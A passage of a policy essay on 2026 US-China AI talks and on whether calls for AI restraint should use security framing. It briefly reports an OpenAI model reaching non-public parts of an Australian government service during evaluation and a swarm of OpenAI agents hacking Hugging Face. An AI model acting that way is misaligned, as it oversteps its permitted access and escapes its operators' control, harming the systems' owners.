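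On 20 September Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Three days later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways to verify commitments and a global alert system. This was a securitizing move on behalf of everyone, addressed to the body with the most authority to act on it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Trump had told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology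 "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China’s position also." Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that Xi also offered to work with Trump to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

The two governments described the summit's two commitments in slightly different terms, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with another exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

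*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Chinese officials immediately ignored any such agreement. The difference in wording matters less than it seems, because Trump uses the phrase for AI of every kind. But the phrase could mislead readers into thinking that the two governments have opened negotiations about systems far more capable than people, when they have agreed to exchange views about AI in general.

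### What counts as an incident?

Two days before the leaders met again, neither government had explained which incidents it would report, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why a reporting threshold is hard to set. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If the United States had to report only incidents that affected China, it would have reported neither, although agents that could break into Hugging Face might have broken into a Chinese company just as easily. A requirement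 to report every serious loss of control would have meant telling its main rival about a failure at a leading American laboratory, perhaps before the company had fixed the weakness.

Speed is another difficulty, because companies learn of an incident before governments do. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes the Singaporean AI governance researcher Manoj Harjani and names the absence of companies as a key gap in the plan. A law that California passed in 2025 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, which would be far too slow for a government trying to work out whether it was under attack.

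The government receiving an alert also has to believe it. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. It could also mistake a cyberattack for an accident if the government that ordered it used the channel to blame a runaway model. To be convincing, an honest government might have to hand over logs showing what the model did, and these could reveal how it works. Cold War officials had less of this problem with missiles, because the other side could see a launch. An AI incident that stays inside one country is more like the false alarms that both superpowers kept to themselves.

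The two governments might not answer each other's calls in a crisis. Beijing let American calls go unanswered after the collision near Hainan in 2001 and after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Lim and Kok add that American officials could not reach their counterparts after bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The governments partly addressed this weakness at the September summit, where they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

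The best argument for the channel is that it needs little trust to be useful. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that it only requires each side to accept that both are vulnerable. He thought named contacts and an agreed way of classifying incidents would help officials establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. The governments had announced neither by mid-November.

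### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' third meeting of the year would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

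Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said that China and the United States should coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His remark takes up one sentence in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), after drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, which makes AI sound like a trade matter. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no agreed safety mechanism.

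Earlier that day Trump had told the assembled leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News agencies disagree about what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. Anadolu's Turkish-language report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says he opposed "globalist" regulation, which would leave room for strict American rules that the IANS wording excludes. "Globalist" fits his September speech better. Under either wording, he ruled out the kind of agreement that Amodei had proposed.

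On 20 November Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, 2026). This agreement covers more than the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons but is less strict, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. It is unclear whether a small drone that chose its own target would break the agreement, because that would be a military decision made without a person but hardly a major action.

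Neither of Xinhua's reports mentions the agreement on military decisions. Perhaps Chinese officials thought Xi's sentence about human control already covered it, or did not think they had agreed to anything. In either case, China has not made a public commitment like the one it made at Lima. The United States has not clearly changed its policy, since a Pentagon directive dating from 2012 already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

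In the same interview Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He insisted that this competition would not affect the military agreement, and he may be right, since the hotline survived a much more dangerous contest. But he treats a model's nationality as the source of the danger, and the attack on Hugging Face makes that view hard to defend. The agents that attacked the company were American, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model.

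It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Bessent and He, who lead it, spoke by video on 6 November, but Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports a Chinese protest about trade restrictions and no discussion of AI. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date. Neither Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview mentions a session, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised session. If they did, no public account shows that it included the exchange on testing Bessent had expected.

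The presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship and were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The summit would be an early opportunity to publish a list of reportable incidents or to put the military agreement in a text that both governments release.

### The wider efforts and who stayed out

Other governments have tried to write the shared rules that Trump rejects. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. One safety group complained that the document was too weak.

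Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The United States has a veto in the Security Council, and Trump had already criticised such schemes at the General Assembly. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he wanted nations to agree that people must always stay in control.

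China could easily agree to that principle, since it is almost exactly what Xi said in Washington and Shenzhen. Independent checks on Chinese laboratories would be harder for Beijing to accept, and the United States might object to both the principle and the checks. Both countries belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block a compact or weaken it until it required nothing.

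China has its own coalition, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Its members talk about access as well as safety. Pakistan, a founding member, objected at the Security Council to turning safety rules into "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg interprets as a criticism of American chip controls.

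Campaigners against landmines met the same obstacle in 1996 and went ahead without the great powers, with considerable effect. The method suits AI less well because dozens of countries could each clear their own mines, whereas American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. The Paris Call partly avoids this problem because some of those companies signed it without their government. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary promise whenever a competitor gets too close.

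### Measuring the record

The table applies the tests from the start of this section to each occasion on which the two governments dealt with each other.

| Occasion | Humanity named as threatened? | AI itself named as the threat? | Accepted by both? | Given up by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | By implication | Yes, through misuse or loss of control | Yes | Nothing |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint text | No joint text | Only that talks were useful | Nothing |
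| Lima, November 2024 | By implication | Only in decisions on nuclear weapons | Yes | Nothing either was known to want |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No | No; Bessent named non-state actors | A dialogue | Nothing |
| Washington, September 2026 | No | Only as "risks and benefits" | Yes, in differing texts | Some secrecy, if the channel works |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By Xi, by implication | By Xi; Trump spoke of "bad elements" | No common text on AI | Nothing that both have confirmed |

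The right-hand column matters most. In 1946 Baruch described a threat to all humanity and got no agreement, while the officials who set up the hotline made the world somewhat safer without settling whose survival was at stake. The record in that column is nearly empty. The largest concession under discussion in 2026 was looser chip controls, which Xi wanted from Trump, and Washington tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

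The columns on language show a shift since 2023, when both governments signed a warning of catastrophic harm from AI itself. The capabilities that worried them have since become far more real, but American leaders have become less willing to describe the technology as the danger, while Xi has repeated that it must stay under human control. China gives up little by saying this. It makes Beijing look responsible next to Trump, and a country that is somewhat behind can support human control in principle without slowing down. Public statements are also poor evidence of what either leader believes.

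Even so, the leaders' beliefs about each other matter. In the game of racing and holding back, a government that sees medium danger holds back only if it is confident that its rival will too. Trump has written publicly that China also wants to leave AI exactly where it is, while Xi has publicly asked for coordination on safety. If Trump believes what he wrote, he has no reason to expect Chinese restraint, and the dialogue has not yet achieved its most useful purpose, which is to give each side confidence that the other will hold back.

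The September agreements look most like the Cold War measures against accidental war. Both governments fear a misunderstanding, and each can still regard the other as the main threat. In 1963 the hotline agreement came less than seven weeks before the test ban, but by then American and Soviet officials had been negotiating over nuclear testing for nearly five years. American and Chinese officials, by comparison, had held two confirmed sessions on AI, one in Geneva and one in New York.

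## Should those who want restraint speak the language of security?

The agreements that Washington and Beijing made in 2026 required little of either government. People who want firmer limits on AI still have to persuade officials and voters, and how they describe the danger may affect what limits they get. Some would take the case to defence and intelligence agencies. Others would warn of a threat to all of humanity, and others would leave AI to regulators like those for medicines and aircraft. Some critics distrust security arguments no matter who makes them.

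### Going through the security agencies

Governments can act quickly when they use security powers. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep it from foreigners. By contrast, after biologists called for caution over gene splicing in July 1974, the National Institutes of Health took almost two years to issue rules, which covered only research it paid for.

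The other attraction of security language is political support, which came up repeatedly in forum replies to *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024), a post that criticised *Situational Awareness* for making China the threat. One reader, writing as Trump was about to become the Republican candidate, saw too much opposition to any sensible AI policy and thought national security officials might have enough influence with Republicans to overcome it. Seth Herd agreed that Aschenbrenner had neglected the idea of AI as a threat to humanity. Though highly uncertain, Herd still thought Aschenbrenner's course was more likely to be the right one.

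The first reader proposed only talking to national security officials, but expected this to lead more or less inevitably to a government crash programme. Deogin makes roughly the same objection. He argues that once officials believe national survival depends on AI, they will not slow down even with a comfortable lead, and that scientists who urge caution will lose influence, as they did after 1945. He adds that governments can protect models from theft through ordinary politics, without claiming that national survival is at stake.

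Deogin also argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might cost so much that only a government that feared for its survival would pay for it, so describing AGI as a security matter would bring it closer. This argument has aged badly, because private investors have put enormous sums into American AI without such a government programme.

Advocates of the security route can reply that officials might be persuaded that racing is bad for their own country. Gideon Futerman, whose forum handle is Deogin, later tried this himself when he co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*. A shorter version for general readers, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China would rationally regard an American project as a threat to its existence.

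This reply has some historical support, since Nixon gave up germ weapons and American generals accepted the test ban in the national interest. But Nixon's commanders had little use for those weapons, and the generals got safeguards in return for accepting the ban. Today's generals want AI, and in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk after the company raised concerns about military uses of its models. Security officials may well accept the argument for restraint and still refuse to apply it to their own forces.

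### Speaking for humanity

An AI system that escaped human control would endanger Americans and Chinese alike, so rules that bind only one country's companies do not match the danger. A moratorium, shared inspections or a single international project would match it better. Deogin argues that governments will not seriously consider any of these while they think falling behind would be fatal, and that describing AI as a threat to humanity keeps all three options open.

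He also thinks the case is easier to make for AI than for the climate, because halting the most advanced AI work would disrupt far fewer lives than giving up fossil fuels, and because the heads of leading AI companies have publicly said the technology could cause human extinction, which makes it harder for them to deny the danger later. The second point has turned out weaker than he hoped. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but OpenAI later argued that state AI laws could undermine national security.

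The main difficulty is that nobody has the authority to speak for humanity, and a rival will ask what the speaker stands to gain. Baruch told the United Nations in 1946 that the world had to choose between life and death, and Molotov answered that the American plan was a way to keep a monopoly. Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for shared rules in September 2026, but the company he runs wants the United States and its allies to keep a lead over China. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the rules would help preserve that lead.

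One reply is that no single speaker is needed. The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration each spoke for themselves. A government can also make its warning more believable by accepting a limit before asking others to, as six of Oppenheimer's advisers proposed for the hydrogen bomb. But this may not be enough on its own. After the United States renounced germ weapons, Soviet officials who could not inspect its programme assumed it was merely hidden. A country that stopped training its largest AI models would find this easier to prove, at least while training needs data centres that satellites can see.

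Stephen Clare, another reader of the post, thought it treated the problem too much as a choice between narratives. He argued that if either side can gain a decisive advantage by breaking a treaty, the incentive to break it remains however leaders describe the danger. He agreed that Aschenbrenner had dismissed cooperation too quickly, but said critics had to show that the security route was more dangerous on balance than pursuing an agreement. An agreement might collapse, he said, or bring its own risks, such as the spread of the technology or lasting authoritarian rule. Futerman answered that states that care more about safety than dominance might reach a stable agreement, and that predicting a race can help cause one.

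Clare is right about incentives, though leaders act on the incentives they believe they face, and those beliefs can change. If a government comes to see a race as more catastrophic, breaking the treaty looks less attractive. Futerman is less convincing about time. He notes that governments drew up and negotiated the Baruch Plan in only a year, but the negotiations failed, so they are no evidence that governments could reach an agreement that fast.

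### Leaving AI to ordinary regulators

Abiri objects that security framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival". Ordinary regulation allows people to bargain over those choices and change their minds. The United States, for instance, loosened its rules on gene splicing from 1978 as the feared hazards failed to appear, and governments tightened the ozone treaty when the scientific findings became more alarming. Deogin points out that most of what AI safety advocates have achieved, including technical standards, tests of models and company safety policies, came about without anyone treating AI as an emergency. He still thinks that a successful appeal on behalf of humanity would probably be safer in the long run.

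In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make the fullest argument for keeping these decisions in public hands. They argue that people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it, and that large, varied groups make fewer mistakes than small groups of similar experts. They also see democracy as a safeguard, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a danger that could kill many of them. As evidence, they cite citizens' assemblies on climate change, which recommended far-reaching policies, and surveys that found little public support for using nuclear weapons.

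Public opinion about nuclear weapons is less encouraging than those surveys. Few Americans ranked nuclear war among the country's biggest problems, even when many thought it might kill them. Voters may be more cautious than their leaders when asked directly, as in an assembly, but still give the subject little thought when they vote.

Ordinary politics has nevertheless prevailed over security arguments at least once on AI, when the Senate dropped the ban on state AI laws despite the advertisements about China. In other fields, security arguments have won out. Charlie Harrison, replying to Deogin's post, argued that treating the internet as a security matter after September 2001 held back US privacy regulation.

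The serious objection to ordinary regulation is that it is slow. Thirteen years passed between the first scientific warning about chlorofluorocarbons and the Montreal Protocol. If AI systems begin to improve their successors within months, a regulator who waits for evidence, consults the industry and defends the rule in court will be too late.

Regulators can act within days, however, if the law already gives them the power. On 13 March 2019 the US aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, three days after a crash in Ethiopia, without anyone claiming that the nation was in danger. A law could similarly allow a regulator to suspend an AI model when a test shows a particular ability. Legislators would have to agree beforehand on how much danger is too much, and Khlaaf and Myers West note that governments have not done so for AI. The US aviation authority also acted only after a second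 crash in five months. The two crashes had killed 346 people, and other countries had grounded the aircraft first.

### Distrusting security talk

Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023), the scholar who proposed riskification, question Nathan Sears's idea of existential security, which would make humanity's survival the aim of security policy. They ask who would decide what counts as humanity and what protecting it requires. Speaking of one threatened species hides that some people create much more of the danger than others, and some suffer much more from it. Conquerors who claimed to act for civilisation also used to class some peoples as savages outside it.

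Hobson and Corry then question the move from threats to risks, because almost any condition might one day lead to harm. They warn that if governments apply emergency politics to every such condition, the emergency could spread into everything. They also doubt that the idea of security can simply be extended from the state to the planet, because that idea grew out of national sovereignty and the Cold War. They fear that existential security would in practice mean "the practices of a global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states, and that the interests of the strongest could be presented as those of everyone.

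Their warning example is the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", published in 2019 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually reach capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely unless it changes how it governs itself. He imagined a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence would fail there, because even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people.

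The world would be protected against most such cases if states policed their citizens closely enough to stop almost any individual and some authority could make states cooperate. As an example of such policing, Bostrom described a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear while software watched for suspicious behaviour. He also considered locking up anyone with a greater than 1% chance of attacking a city. At that threshold, about 99 innocent people would go to prison for each real attacker, and he thought the public would probably support this once a few cities had been destroyed.

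Hobson and Corry go too far in treating these measures as something Bostrom advocated. He wrote that the hypothesis gave one reason in favour of such powers, that he was offering no overall judgement, and that building them risked creating a ready-made tool for tyranny. Cremer and Kemp have a better complaint. Bostrom's paper had a box headed "Policy Implications", and a later article for the public urged readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider whether fundamental changes might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. An ambitious ruler could quote those passages and leave out the caveats.

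Cremer and Kemp call governments' tendency to use emergencies to increase their power the "Stomp Reflex". The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the surveillance that grew out of such laws lasted for many years. Nuclear weapons led Americans to give one person the power to start a war that could kill tens of millions, and to accept much more government secrecy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also warn that governments can use security framing to justify authoritarian measures. One study that Cremer and Kemp cite found that, in natural disasters of similar severity, more people died where leaders used more emergency provisions. The result is suggestive, but badly prepared governments may both use more of these provisions and lose more lives.

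The strength of the surveillance argument depends partly on how much computing power dangerous AI requires. If building a dangerous system takes an enormous data centre, inspectors need to watch only a few companies. The danger to liberty would be far greater if people could run or modify such a system on ordinary computers, which cheaper training and published weights both make more likely. Bostrom thought that watching citizens would help little when the problem was competition between states.

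Another criticism concerns the stories people tell about AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024 and read 81 papers about AI and existential risk. Almost none discussed the chips, money, ownership or politics that any future AI would depend on. Many gave probabilities and dates, which Bareis and colleagues think make guesses seem precise and turn the people who make them into experts others feel obliged to listen to. They want researchers to pay more attention to how AI is built and used now.

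They also say that catastrophic narratives are already "creating political lock-in effects", which would mean that early policies built around extinction are becoming hard to reverse. The examples do not show this. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a 2023 speech, but the AI Act that followed deals mainly with present harms. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophic risk. Bareis and colleagues also credit the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance with helping to bring the existential-risk agenda into American policy. But Andreessen argued against safety regulation and Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", so they are better evidence that race framing took hold.

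The review's judgment that loss of control is mostly speculation is also out of date. The swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not threaten extinction, but it was a serious loss of control. The complaint about missing material conditions holds up better, because an inspector would have to count chips and data centres.

Advocates of restraint can object that distrust of security language offers no plan. People who refuse to talk about security leave the word to those who use it to argue for speed. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, calls visions of countries competing for AGI "hardly more reassuring" than those of a robot apocalypse. But some critics do want action. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to consider banning dangerous technologies outright, and they complain that people who study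 extinction too readily assume technological progress can't be stopped. Their example is a 1976 convention against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research on the technology. No army depended on it, so the example fits the pattern of the other bans.

### Evidence that should change minds

The choice between regulators and security agencies depends most on how much warning there is of a dangerous system. If tests keep revealing dangerous abilities well before companies release their models, ordinary regulators have time to act. If those abilities appear suddenly, or while a company is still using a model internally, the case for agencies with emergency powers and access to secret work is much stronger.

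Someone inclined towards the security agencies should look for cases where officials upheld a limit that their own armed forces disliked. One such decision would be stronger evidence than any number of speeches. Orders that restrained only foreigners would not count, and neither would cases where a company suffered for being cautious.

Speaking for humanity is the hardest to test, since leaders can do it without giving anything up. Researchers could randomly assign Americans and Chinese people to read about either a shared danger or a national race, then ask everyone whether they support the same binding treaty. A large difference would show that the wording matters to the public, though not necessarily to governments. Declassified records could one day show whether officials changed their positions after hearing such an appeal. Until then, the best sign would be a government giving up something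 it wanted.

Critics of security talk would have to reconsider if emergency powers over AI reliably lapsed. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 within 18 days, which is mild evidence against the critics. But the White House decided to approve OpenAI's early customers one by one and was slow to publish the testing framework, which is evidence for them.

### Using more than one language

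Campaigners already mix these approaches. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and says that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 British lawmakers backed the campaign, which former Labour MP Luciana Berger is leading. Abroad, ControlAI calls protecting Germans from superintelligence a national security priority and asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" agreement to prohibit it.

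A statement like the British one can attract both people who fear China and people who fear the technology, which probably helps explain the number of signatures. Those supporters may disagree over an actual bill. The campaign needs limits on British and American models as well as Chinese ones, and people who fear China would accept limits on Chinese models more readily.

The choice between "safety" and "security" matters less in talks with Beijing than English speakers might expect. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a dangerous narrowing of focus, because "security" usually implies an adversary. The same article notes that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. A Chinese reader therefore has to work out from a proposal's provisions whether AI *ānquán* refers to preventing accidents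 or to defending against adversaries.

A government could also speak of a shared danger abroad and rely on ordinary regulation at home. The American officials who negotiated the ozone treaty did something similar, though they spoke more of risk than of survival. They already had a domestic law that would bind their own companies, which gave them a reason to want foreign companies bound too. If American law could stop an unsafe AI model, the government could likewise show China a limit that American laboratories had to obey, and those laboratories would want their Chinese competitors to face the same limit.

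Speaking of a shared danger abroad and a race at home is much harder, because each audience hears what the other is told. Kennedy managed it in 1963 by talking of common survival in June and promising senators new weapons work in August. This worked partly because the test ban allowed that work to continue underground. A limit on the most capable AI models would leave less room for such a bargain, because officials would be promising to continue the work the limit is meant to stop.
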